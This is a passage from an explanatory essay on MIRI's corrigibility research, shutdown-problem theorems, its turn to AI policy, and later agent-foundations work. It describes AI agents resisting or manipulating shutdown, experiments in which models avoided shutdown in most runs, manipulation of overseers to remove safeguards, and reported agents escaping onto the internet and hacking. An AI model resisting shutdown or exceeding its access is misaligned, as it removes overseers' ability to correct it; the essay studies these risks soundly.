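The other failure occurs when the agent's score depends on chance. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 10 points for heads and nothing for tails, and nobody plans to press the button. If the agent only watches, it expects 5 points. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then go unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected score given no press would be 10, and the adjustment would give it 10 after tails as well. The agent therefore builds the arm. A more capable agent without access to its own button might plan to do something destructive after any disappointing result, so that people would shut it down.

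Soares and colleagues thought the coin problem might be fixable. The agent treats "nobody pressed the button" as evidence that the coin came up heads, when it should ask what would have happened if nobody had pressed. A good theory of such questions was one of the aims of MIRI's decision theory, and the five-and-ten problem shows how hard they are. The machinery problem seemed harder to fix, because it comes from the compensation itself. Another version, by Armstrong, avoids it, but his agent acts as if it has false beliefs and takes bad gambles.

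They also rejected the simpler idea of adding penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button. An agent that still had an incentive to resist would look for a kind of deception the penalty did not cover. If a toaster burns the bread, they wrote, its designers should not add a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

The 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues ended by calling the field "wide open", so *AGI Ruin* did not reveal a new failure, but the explanation had changed. In 2015 Soares and colleagues suspected that their own framework was at fault and suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation altogether. By 2022 Yudkowsky was blaming the nature of general intelligence. He wrote that training a capable system to be corrigible is like teaching a system that has learned arithmetic to make an exception for 222 + 222 and answer 555. This is a much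 stronger claim, and the 2015 theorems do not prove it, because they only show what goes wrong with particular formulas.

Yudkowsky still thought corrigibility was less hopeless than building an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection and never needs correcting.

### What later researchers made of the problem

Other people kept looking for a formula. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examined a cruder form of indifference, in which the compensation matches what the system would expect once it reaches a state where people can press the button. Such a system can still gain by avoiding that state. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) built on the 2015 requirements and warned that an agent that accepts changes to its goals may manipulate people into removing safeguards.

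*Human Control* (2023) reported that no algorithm yet met all the original criteria in general. It described a variant, causal indifference, that does better than Armstrong's method. A causally indifferent agent prepares to follow shutdown instructions and avoids building machines that ignore them, which addresses the heavy-machinery problem. *Absolutist AI* (2023) said corrigibility research had reached "something of an impasse" and proposed giving an AI duties to leave the button alone and to obey it. The AI would still want to find loopholes in its duties, so its designers would face much the same alignment problem.

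A different approach relies on uncertainty. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described in 2017, an AI tries to give a person what she wants but is unsure what that is. If she reaches for the switch, the AI takes this as evidence that it is about to do something bad, and lets her turn it off. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the AI must already be trying to serve human wishes, and that getting it to do so is an unsolved problem. The paper offers a construction that it says works for any goal.

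Soares and colleagues had raised a related objection in 2015. Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction and let it learn what satisfies them. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The AI's uncertainty about its goal helps only if the programmers have correctly described what it should be uncertain about.

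The philosopher Elliott Thornley took up the suggestion of abandoning ordinary utility maximisation. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) sets out a theorem that Thornley published in 2024. The theorem assumes, among other things, that an agent has consistent preferences and cares about tampering with its shutdown button only because of the results. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers to be shut down.

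Thornley's proposed solution is an agent that has preferences only between histories of the same length. It prefers three coins to two over the same period, but has no preference between a short run and a long one. Its preferences are "incomplete" because it does not rank some pairs of options at all. Indifference would not be enough, because an agent indifferent between one coin from a short run and three from a long one would prefer the long run if it offered four. The agent with incomplete preferences would still have no preference. No single utility function can describe it, since any two numbers can be ranked.

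Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained systems to behave this way in 2026. Their agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could press a button that made the game longer. The researchers scored how evenly an agent spread its choices over the possible game lengths with −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, an agent that picks each half the time scores 1, and one that picks the longer game 90% of the time scores about 0.47. They also compared the coins an agent collected with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The agents came close to the best possible result on both measures.

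Thorstad objects that making the agent safe in this way makes it much less useful. Suppose a long game yields 100 coins and a short one yields 1. An ordinary agent would always choose the long game, but the trained agent chooses it only half the time and averages about 50 coins. The loss can be arbitrarily large, and Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. Thornley's statement of the problem is also narrower than MIRI's, because it does not explicitly require an agent to make the machines it builds obedient too. The approach is the kind of departure that the 2015 paper had suggested, but the training results so far come from very simple worlds.

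Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as dangerous as MIRI thought. He argues that an urgent request to shut down is evidence that something may be badly wrong, and that an agent with some respect for human wishes would take notice. He compares such an agent to his dog, which does not always do what he wants but will not eat him. This is a fair criticism of any argument that goes straight from Thornley's theorem to catastrophe, but it does not address the AI that drugs people, which resists shutdown because it has learned the wrong account of what they want.

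Experiments have not settled the matter. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for another would trigger a shutdown. Three models from 2025 (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When told to allow shutdown, o3 avoided it in 2% of runs and GPT-5 in none, but Grok 4 still did so in 72%. Researchers at DeepMind removed the behaviour in three leading models by telling the models how to comply. Thorstad attributes the resistance mostly to unclear instructions. But Yudkowsky had predicted that many reasons to resist would appear only in much more capable systems, and such tests cannot rule that out.

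### What one group's failure shows

Christiano replied to *AGI Ruin* within weeks, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepted much of it, including that powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control from people, and that no existing alignment plan was very likely to work without a lot of revision. But he thought Yudkowsky had based his confidence about the difficulty of alignment largely on his own experience of working on it. Christiano wrote that MIRI's failed search was "not much evidence" that corrigibility was unworkable.

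He reasoned that society had done very little work on alignment, and that MIRI would probably fail to solve most of the problems that established research fields solve routinely. Since MIRI would be expected to fail whether or not a solution exists, its failure is only weak evidence that none does. Thornley, a philosopher outside MIRI, gave this argument some support by finding a promising option after dropping an assumption that the 2015 formulas had kept.

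In addition to citing the failed search, Yudkowsky argued that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, and Thornley's theorem confirms a version of this for agents whose preferences meet its conditions. Christiano considered Yudkowsky's reasoning about such incentives too sloppy to justify his confidence. They disagree mainly about whether training will produce agents of that kind. Christiano compared training to animal breeding, in which breeders do not need a formula for friendliness. He thought that if people had carefully bred humans to be friendly and corrigible, those humans would probably remain friendly and corrigible across the present range of human ability, and might lose those traits only far beyond it.

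Christiano's argument is a weak defence of MIRI's theory. It excuses the failure on the grounds that MIRI was too small to be likely to succeed, but that is also a reason to doubt that MIRI would have solved the problem with a few more years. And if developers can train corrigibility into a system gradually, they have less need of the formula that MIRI was looking for.

### Too slow, and a tiny scrap of hope

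In mid-2022, a reader was surprised to hear that MIRI's leaders, Soares and Yudkowsky, considered their past efforts a failure. The reader had assumed that MIRI's strategy still centred on something like an AI that pursues what humanity would want on reflection, with logical induction and decision theory as part of the technical framework. Bensinger replied that some researchers were still working on MIRI's earlier programmes, but that Soares and Yudkowsky were no longer putting their own effort into any of them because they thought AGI would arrive too soon for the rate of progress so far. As he understood it, they thought the research was producing results, but too slowly.

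Bensinger also defended the theory itself. He thought logical induction might be an idealised version of part of how general problem-solving works, or a step towards finding such a part, and that it was progress in understanding how very capable AI systems would reason. Soares and Yudkowsky had not reviewed his comment, and he warned that he might have their views slightly wrong. It is still the most direct statement from this period that MIRI's leaders no longer expected the work to move fast enough, while people at MIRI still valued its content.

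In December 2022, another reader asked about MIRI's current plan. Bensinger answered that MIRI had no organisational plan for solving alignment, and that Soares and Yudkowsky were spending much of their time explaining their views to others and watching for promising ideas. Bensinger had asked some colleagues for comments, but was again speaking for himself. About a year later, MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably rank above research.

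He described two grades MIRI gave to research ideas. An idea with a "significant amount of hope" would become the focus of the whole organisation, as the 2017 programme had been until late 2020. An idea with only a "tiny scrap of hope" would get funding, at MIRI or elsewhere, if it did not already have enough. Several ideas had reached the lower grade, but none the higher one.

MIRI's researchers could pursue whatever they thought best, and Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and others had continued to work on problems related to embedded agency. Bensinger said that none of this work seemed promising enough to concentrate on, but that it was worth funding because alignment mattered so much and the world had so little idea how to make progress. He thought the same might still be true of the abandoned 2017 programme.

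## Why did MIRI turn to policy and part with its theory team in 2023 and 2024?

By the end of 2022, MIRI had no research idea promising enough to organise itself around. A year later, its new main plan was to persuade governments to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI. Malo Bourgon, whom MIRI had announced as chief executive in October 2023, set out the plan in a strategy update in January 2024. The Agent Foundations team left at the end of June 2024.

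### Less hope in research, more in governments

MIRI wrote that it had until recently put much more hope in alignment research than in an international ban on advanced AI, because a ban would be so hard to agree on and enforce. It had held this view even though alignment researchers had made so little progress. Bourgon said MIRI changed direction because it had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because its public warnings were better received than it had expected.

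OpenAI's language models made MIRI less hopeful about technical research. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 a few months later, and the models impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected. These staff now found it more plausible that developers could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no new algorithms. That weakened an old argument for theory, which was Nate Soares's hope in 2016 that basic research could change which kind of AI arrives first. Basic research can hardly do that if developers already have most of the ideas they need.

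Meanwhile, the public discussion changed quickly. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems stronger than GPT-4. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in TIME that six months was not enough and argued for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, enforced by an international agreement. His article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week, and according to Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, it led to worried questions at a White House press briefing.

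In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom MIRI (2024) described as the three most cited AI researchers. That December, Bourgon was one of sixteen people invited to a US Senate forum on AI risk. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened it by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was. MIRI would not have predicted this much interest at the start of the year.

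All this was good evidence that people would listen, but much weaker evidence that governments would agree to a halt. The extinction statement did not ask for one, and the company heads who signed it went on building larger models. MIRI itself wrote that its policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", and that it preferred them because every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. Since MIRI became gloomier about research and more hopeful about policy at the same time, its new priorities do not show how much confidence it had lost in its own theory.

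Bourgon listed three objectives, in this order:

1. Policy: make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.
2. Communications: explain MIRI's view of the situation to a broad audience, mainly in support of the policy work.
3. Research: keep supporting a range of projects, including some alignment research and some work for the other two objectives.

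If governments were not ready for a halt, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or freeze the whole field later. It thought this could become useful if a serious but survivable AI disaster alarmed politicians. It had also become more doubtful that alignment research would produce anything in time unless policy slowed AI development first.

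### A median of nine years

In autumn 2023 most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll about when AGI would arrive, using a definition from the forecasting site Metaculus. The median answer was 9 years, and a majority expected AGI in under 10. The mean was 14.6 years, and much of the difference between the mean and the median came from one person who answered 52.

By then MIRI had been working on agent foundations for about ten years, and the median researcher expected the field to have roughly another ten. The first ten had produced logical induction and a much clearer list of problems, but no formula for an agent that accepts correction. At that pace, few people would expect a finished theory by the early 2030s.

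One reader of the update pointed out that research does not always move at a steady pace. Late nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they thought light travelled through. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity, but they were too attached to the old notions of space and time to take the last step, which Albert Einstein then took. The reader guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. On this view, MIRI had little reason to think that unenhanced people could not solve the problem within ten years. The comparison with physics is a little generous to alignment, because Einstein's contemporaries had precise experiments to explain and alignment theorists have had nothing similar.

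Another reader, who had been arguing with MIRI since 2011, said that MIRI had then been overconfident that it could quickly solve both AGI and alignment, and was now probably overconfident that alignment was hard. The reader put the chance of losing most of the future's value through failed alignment at about 50%, and thought this more than enough to justify a pause. So a person can support much of MIRI's policy without sharing its despair about research. Someone replying for MIRI was less sure of that, and said they would be much less keen on government intervention if they thought researchers might solve alignment in time.

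### A dissent in the footnotes

MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, and it printed an objection from one of its managers below the announcement. The note is attributed only to "Lisa". This was Lisa Thiergart, who according to Stewart managed MIRI's research programme, and whom MIRI thanks in the update for her comments.

Thiergart agreed that a push on policy and communications could help in the short term, but she thought research was MIRI's "greater comparative advantage" in the medium to long term and wanted more staff doing empirical work. She doubted that public arguments based on philosophy would achieve much regulation within one to three years. She expected more from technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, aimed at regulators, government science advisers and decision-makers in AI companies. She also thought someone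 independent of the companies needed to work out how to write safety standards that measure the right things.

Thiergart mentioned agent foundations once, as experience that MIRI could draw on to produce theoretical frameworks for regulation, and did not defend it as a route to aligned AI. She did not dispute that alignment research was going too slowly. She disagreed with MIRI's leaders mainly about whom to persuade and with what kind of evidence, and MIRI soon acted on part of her advice. By April 2024 she and Peter Barnett were the first members of a new technical governance team, which MIRI hoped to expand to five to eight people by the end of the year.

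### How the theory team left

MIRI announced in a mid-2024 newsletter that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers. It explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team, but that rapid AI progress had made them increasingly pessimistic about such work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". MIRI praised the team for "stellar work" and for making a real attempt at one of the most important problems facing humanity.

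The theory team had already lost its central place. In 2021 and 2022 it stayed the same size, and MIRI made no effort to expand it. MIRI's leaders were impatient with practical research as well as theory. In May 2024 MIRI shut down the Visible Thoughts Project, which had offered more than $1 million for a data set that would train language models to show more of their inner workings. MIRI had called the idea a long shot when the project began in 2021, and by 2024 machine learning had changed so much that a data set that would have been useful in 2022 was no longer worth waiting for.

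Before deciding on a separation, senior managers considered giving the team a new focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. In fiscal sponsorship, an established charity receives and administers money that donors have reserved for a particular project. MIRI had a similar arrangement with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. The newsletter gives no reason for rejecting these options except that parting ways "made the most sense".

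Abram Demski, who was on the team, described the same events more bluntly. He wrote that MIRI had eliminated the team as part of its change of strategy, and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. He had spent much of the first half of the year taking part in the decision, and later applying for grants and looking for work. Several people, some of them at MIRI, had told him to carry on with roughly the same research, so some of his former colleagues apparently still thought it was worth doing even though MIRI no longer wanted to fund it.

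Senior managers' limited attention may explain the decision, but a shortage of money does not. MIRI projected that it would spend $5.6 million in 2024, less than it had planned, and finish the year with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. Under fiscal sponsorship, donors would have paid for the team, but it would still have taken some time from MIRI's managers. When MIRI closed the Visible Thoughts Project, it said that a lack of executive capacity held back many of its ambitions, and that it had hoped the prize would attract someone able to run the project without much supervision.

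The team also had reasons to prefer a complete split from MIRI. One outside supporter drafted an open letter against the decision but never published it. After talking to the researchers, this person concluded that they would be better off in their own organisation, where they could raise money and choose their problems without answering to leaders who had little hope in the work. Another sympathiser thought a split would let MIRI be more controversial politically and let the theorists seek grants from people who disliked MIRI's campaign.

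### What would a halt be for?

One reader of the newsletter could see why this research no longer fitted MIRI's focus, but was surprised that MIRI would not even sponsor it. The reader asked why MIRI would not want to support research on problems that it believed somebody had to solve. A halt in AI development is useful because people can use the extra time. Under MIRI's own first objective, the halt should last until humanity's knowledge "has drastically changed", and agent foundations was an attempt to produce some of that new knowledge.

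The more MIRI expects its campaign for a halt to succeed, the more it should want somebody to be doing theory, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the theory has a 1% chance of being ready in time if AI development continues and a 30% chance if governments impose a long halt, and that the chance of such a halt is 5%. The theory's overall chance is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30%, or 2.45%, and about three-fifths of this comes from the case in which there is a halt. If campaigning doubles the chance of a halt to 10%, the theory's chance rises to 3.9%.

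But this does not prove that the work has to happen now. A reader of MIRI's strategy update on the Effective Altruism Forum made a point about copying human minds into computers that also applies here. Having trained researchers ready at the start of a pause is useful if the pause is short or fragile, but if it is indefinite, there is time to build a field from nothing after it begins. MIRI wanted a very long halt, in which a gap of a few years in the theory would do little harm. The reader thought a limited or fragile pause was more likely, and in that case losing an experienced team would matter much more.

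Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered the objection in the discussion of the newsletter. He wrote that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and that he expected it to sponsor more. He said MIRI's leaders, taken together, did not have enough hope in Agent Foundations to want to keep supporting it themselves, although he thought it was good on balance that it existed. He added that MIRI was open to many kinds of promising projects, including alignment work that would be useful only if there was a pause.

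Bensinger's reply goes further than the newsletter. All alignment research faced the same deadline, and a halt that removed it would help agent foundations as much as any other slow and difficult research. Yet MIRI was willing to fund some alignment research but not agent foundations. Its leaders either thought that other projects would be quicker or had come to doubt that agent foundations would lead to a solution even with more time. Bensinger did not say which, and different leaders may have had different reasons.

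### Smarter people first

Soares and Yudkowsky had a more radical reason not to use a halt in AI development for their old research. According to a footnote in the strategy update, they believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability". They thought people should first find ways to make humans more intelligent, for example by uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program. These smarter people could then work out how to align AI. Others at MIRI had different levels of hope about alignment research.

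Part of the argument was that regulators would struggle to judge whether alignment theory had advanced far enough to make it safe to restart AI development. Soares thought that human enhancement carried far lower risks and that its success would be much easier to judge. Enhancement could also bring some of the benefits that people hope to get from an aligned AGI.

This is a harsher verdict on the research than the newsletter's. A lack of time comes from outside the research, and a halt would fix it. If the researchers are not clever enough, a halt alone would not help, and the next ten years of theory might go much like the last ten. But the verdict applies to everyone working on alignment, by any method, so it does not single out agent foundations as a mistake. It also fits Yudkowsky's remark about a textbook from the future, since he thought the answers exist but no longer expected people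 like himself to find them.

Readers disagreed about whether enhancement was realistic. One thought that selecting embryos over several generations could work, but that gene editing and uploading would not be feasible for decades. Another replied that scientists already knew enough genetic variants to raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points. Several pointed out that these methods would be far too slow without a halt to AI development. Others distrusted uploading because whoever owns the server has absolute power over the person running on it. When someone asked whether MIRI would support such projects, the reply was that it would more likely encourage others to take them up.

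Earlier theory is still useful even if the plan is sound. The reader who had asked what a halt was for noted that MIRI would presumably want to give these enhanced people as much relevant work as possible to build on. Clever newcomers need clear statements of open problems and records of which solutions fail, and agent foundations had produced many of both.

### From theorems to draft treaties

The new strategy produced little at first. MIRI's communications team had two people at the start of 2024 and soon hired three more, but some members were disappointed by how little they published that year. Howe writes in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that everyone at MIRI agreed on the need for a global halt but had surprisingly different ideas about how to achieve it and how audiences think. The veterans knew how clever people in their own circle tend to misread MIRI's arguments, while the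 new writers had taught difficult subjects to ordinary audiences. Each group often doubted that the other's approach would work.

The technical governance team started faster. Within a few months of its launch, it had sent comments to several American agencies and the United Nations on subjects such as AI models that anyone can download. In November 2025 the team published an example of an international agreement to prevent the early creation of superintelligence. The agreement would restrict some kinds of AI research and cap the number of arithmetic operations used in a training run. The team had also compared four ways governments might respond to advanced AI, and judged that only a global halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

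MIRI's best-known work since it turned to policy is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares that came out in September 2025 and became a New York Times bestseller. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The condition about techniques and understanding leaves open the possibility that people could build one safely with a much better theory.

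The book also revived an old complaint about MIRI's theory. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* quoted Clara Collier's review in Asterisk Magazine. Collier objects that Yudkowsky developed his argument with hand-written AI programs in mind, then reached the same conclusions about neural networks trained on human text. Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI, replied that the type of system had never been crucial to the argument. He said that any system powerful enough to do what people want from a superintelligence would be very hard to make safe, and that neural networks are worse because nobody designs their insides. MIRI's public case therefore still relies on the idea behind agent foundations, that one can say useful things about capable agents without knowing how developers will build them, and Collier's objection applies to both.

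Research has become a small part of MIRI's work. In late 2025 MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million that year, close to what it spent in 2020, when its research team was at its largest. In its fundraising post, MIRI describes its communications and governance work at length and then says it still supports "a small amount" of its own alignment research. Bourgon had recently testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. Several members of the US Congress had told MIRI that the book influenced their thinking, though it said it was too early to know whether they would act on it.

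In 2026 MIRI looked more and more like a campaign group. *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a daily news service on AI, which also covers jobs and privacy in the hope that a wider audience will then listen to MIRI's views on extinction. The same update reported six new papers by the governance team and an op-ed in The Hill calling on the US government to lead a worldwide halt. In September, on the first anniversary of the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) described a summer in which AI agents at OpenAI had escaped onto the internet and hacked other companies. MIRI then published a policy statement by Aaron Scher, which Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed, and a memo warning that AI agents may soon be able to operate without any human support.

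Soares, now MIRI's president, has not become more hopeful. Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (2026) reports his estimate that AI could cause human extinction within ten years. He has not paid into his retirement account for a decade, so he stopped around when MIRI released logical induction.

In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign called "Do Not Accept", with a video intended for cinemas and outdoor advertisements in New York. Bourgon said the public had never agreed to the risks that AI companies were taking. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) welcomed the effort but complained that the video does not define superintelligence or explain why it would kill anyone, which is the step viewers are missing, since they already agree that extinction is bad.

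## What has become of the theory since MIRI stopped backing it?

Agent foundations has continued since the theory team left MIRI in June 2024, but the field is small and scattered. A few researchers live on one- or two-year grants, and no organisation has replaced MIRI. These researchers have still proved new theorems, and in 2026 an AI model improved one of the theorems.

### Where the researchers went, and who pays them

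Abram Demski has described his search for funding in the most detail. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he said he planned to keep working on tiling, the question of when an agent can trust a successor. He asked readers for monthly donations, which soon reached about $2,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, advanced him $10,000 and then turned down his application.

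A private donor eventually promised about $100,000. On *Understanding Trust*, a Manifund fundraising page, Demski put the cost of a full year at $144,000, including health insurance and a salary 40% below what he could earn elsewhere. By January 2026, according to his *Understanding Trust project update*, he had funding for 2025 and 2026 and was looking for money for 2027.

Demski also wanted to work in the open, because he thought a lack of outside feedback slowed secret research significantly. He has since taken on four students and held weekly meetings that outsiders can join.

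He knew of nobody else from the old team still working on tiling. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has turned to human intelligence enhancement, the route that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky recommend. Neither he nor Scott Garrabrant, who left to work independently, appears by name in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), which lists most of that year's grants. These four went to people and groups in or near agent foundations:

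| Recipient | Recommended grant |
|---|---|
| Sam Eisenstat's research programme | $593,000 |
| AFFINE, a network for agent foundations | $244,000 |
| James Payor, who has written on tiling | $202,000 |
| CORAL, where Vanessa Kosoy works | $140,000 |

Together they come to about $1.2 million, or 3% of the round's $34 million. MIRI was to receive half of Eisenstat's money on his behalf, an arrangement close to the fiscal sponsorship it had decided against for the whole team a year earlier. Soares and Malo Bourgon also sat on a panel of six evaluators that recommended $251,000 of Eisenstat's grant. The published figures do not show how either scored it.

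Kosoy had long run a separate programme based on learning theory, so the end of MIRI's team affected her less. She is in the mathematics faculty at the Technion in Israel. ARIA, a British government research agency, and Coefficient Giving supported her latest paper. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, doubted MIRI's theory in 2016 but is now paying for some of the work that grew out of it.

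### A shared home that became a seminar

The team's supporters hoped to build a new home for it, but the researchers had not settled on a leader or a common agenda, and some supporters thought it would be a mistake to push them into one. AFFINE, short for Agent Foundations Field Network, applied for grants on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. It received too little to support them all, so they mostly kept raising money separately. Abram Demski's profile at MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, lists him as an AFFINE research scientist.

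In 2026 AFFINE held a month-long seminar in the Czech Republic for thirty participants, with Demski and Kosoy among the mentors. It gave participants time to think about the hardest parts of alignment without having to produce anything. They also taught one another, using an app where they could offer to explain a topic. When asked whether they would recommend the seminar, they gave it an average of 9.1 out of ten, according to *AFFINE a retrospective*. The organisers admit that they cannot measure whether they achieved their main aim of helping people think more freely, and it is too early to look for research results.

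AFFINE has planned a second seminar for January, would like to add a longer fellowship, and still hopes to build a hub that supports several research organisations. But its funding is modest. *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026) describes funding for AI safety as "growing massively", but in Manifund's *AFFINE event prep* the core team of three asked for two months' pay at the minimum wage.

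Researchers also meet through ILIAD, a conference on the mathematics of alignment where Demski has presented papers, and through PIBBSS, which supports research on intelligence across several sciences. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $1 million for PIBBSS in 2025, nearly all of it on condition that other donors contributed.

### Agents without a fixed boundary

Garrabrant's Cartesian frames is closer to the puzzles of embedded agency than the other theory MIRI singled out in 2020. Unlike Alexei, Emmy has no fixed screen and controller, so Garrabrant looked for a way to define what an agent controls and observes without first separating it from its environment.

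A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds has a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible environments, and a rule that assigns a world a · e in W to each option a and environment e. One can picture it as a table with a row for each option and a column for each environment.

Suppose the heating can be on or off and the day can be cold or mild. A frame with two rows, "on" and "off", describes an agent that controls the heating but cannot respond to the weather. With two more rows, "on only if it is cold" and "on only if it is mild", the agent can observe the weather, although the frame contains no thermometer. The agent counts as observing whether it is cold because, for any two rows, some row matches the first on cold days and the second on mild days.

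An agent controls an event if one of its options guarantees the event and another rules it out. Garrabrant's definitions imply that no agent can both control an event and observe it. If it could, it would have an option that rules the event out if it happens and guarantees it if it doesn't, which is a contradiction either way. The road builders who set out to prove a map wrong create the same kind of loop.

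The boundary between agent and environment is a choice, so in a model of the same household, the agent can be the whole family in one frame and a single member in another. Garrabrant used this to define a "subagent". But the theory takes the lists of options and environments as given and does not explain how to find them in a physical system such as a neural network. It also has no probabilities and no rule for choosing well.

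Within a year Garrabrant had a new framework, which he explained in the AXRP podcast episode *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021). He wanted to model situations such as a chess game, in which each player's move depends on a guess about the other's, without assuming "belief" or "agency" from the start. The framework breaks every possible outcome into independent factors. One variable comes before another if it depends on only some of the factors that the other depends on. If the factors are two coin tosses, the first toss comes before whether the coins match, which depends on both. Garrabrant was producing new definitions quickly, but neither framework came with an algorithm that anyone could run.

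### Learning in a world that is only partly described

Infra-Bayesianism, the other highlight of 2020, took six years to develop from a general framework to an efficient algorithm for a special case. Kosoy and Alex Appel designed it for reasoners whose hypotheses may leave out the true environment, a problem that is hard to avoid when the environment includes other agents. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some known class. A player may need a strategy outside the class to learn best against every strategy in it. So even if Alice's strategy is in the class, Bob's may have to be outside it, which would make Alice's assumption about him false.

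Kosoy and Appel let each hypothesis describe the world only partly. An ordinary hypothesis gives one probability distribution for the results of each action, while an infra-Bayesian one can give a set of them, called a credal set. The agent then chooses the action with the best worst case. For example, someone choosing between two couriers might suppose that the first is on time on at least 60% of days and the second on at least 40%. This can be true however complicated the reasons for each delay are.

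Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study this as a repeated game. An adversary secretly picks the true hypothesis. In each round the learner chooses an action, the adversary picks any distribution that the hypothesis allows, and the learner sees the result. After T rounds the learner's regret is

R = T × V − (expected total reward)

where V is the reward per round that the best action guarantees under the true hypothesis. In the courier example V is 0.6, so over 100 days the learner should get close to 60 deliveries on time. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

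Kosoy had shown in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) that for a large class of such games, regret need only grow roughly as √T. She left open whether a computer could achieve this in a reasonable time, and whether the theory would extend to reinforcement learning, where actions also change the situation the learner faces next. Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to reinforcement learning in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), but still without efficient algorithms.

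The 2026 paper gives an efficient algorithm for a special case in which linear equations connect each action to its average result. The learner keeps a set of the combinations of action and average result that it guesses are possible. The set starts small, so it leaves out many bad results and makes the learner optimistic. The learner plays the action that looks best and enlarges the set when the results fall too far outside it.

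In the simpler version of the algorithm, the learner repeats each action for a fixed number of rounds before checking, and its regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3). The better version checks after every round and stops as soon as the results are surprising enough, which reduces the growth to about √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the simpler version would lose 10,000 points and the better version 1,000.

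Kosoy and Pathak also proved that small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, so probably no algorithm solves every case quickly. One such change is to have the possible results form a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions) instead of a ball. The theory now has an efficient learner, but only for a narrow class of problems, and nobody has one for the reinforcement-learning version. Others have started to test the approach, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an advantage over standard methods in the worst case.

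### Concepts that different minds would share

Eisenstat's "condensation" is the most promising new theory from a former member of the team. It concerns when two minds that study the same data will form the same concepts. This matters because people who want to check what an AI is thinking need some reason to expect its concepts to match their own.

Demski's November 2025 review, *Condensation*, explains the idea with the analogy of an information desk. Clerks keep the answers to a known list of questions in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to make the pile of fetched notebooks as small as possible.

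Suppose two answers contain 5 bits of information each and share 3 of them. Together they contain 7 bits. The table shows how many bits the clerk has to fetch.

| How the notebooks are organised | First question | Second question | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook for everything | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| One notebook for each answer | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A shared notebook and two small ones | 5 | 5 | 7 |

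The last arrangement is perfect, because the clerk never fetches more information than the answers contain. The shared notebook acts as a concept, like a textbook on differential equations that helps with both fluid mechanics and population growth. Ordinary compression is judged only by total size, so a single unreadable notebook would be acceptable.

In the mathematical version the notebooks are hidden variables. Their cost for a set of questions Q is

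Σ H(Y | the variables above Y)

with one term for each variable Y that has a tag in Q. H is the average information in bits, and the variables "above" Y are those with all of Y's tags and at least one more. This cost can never be less than the information in the answers, and a condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every Q.

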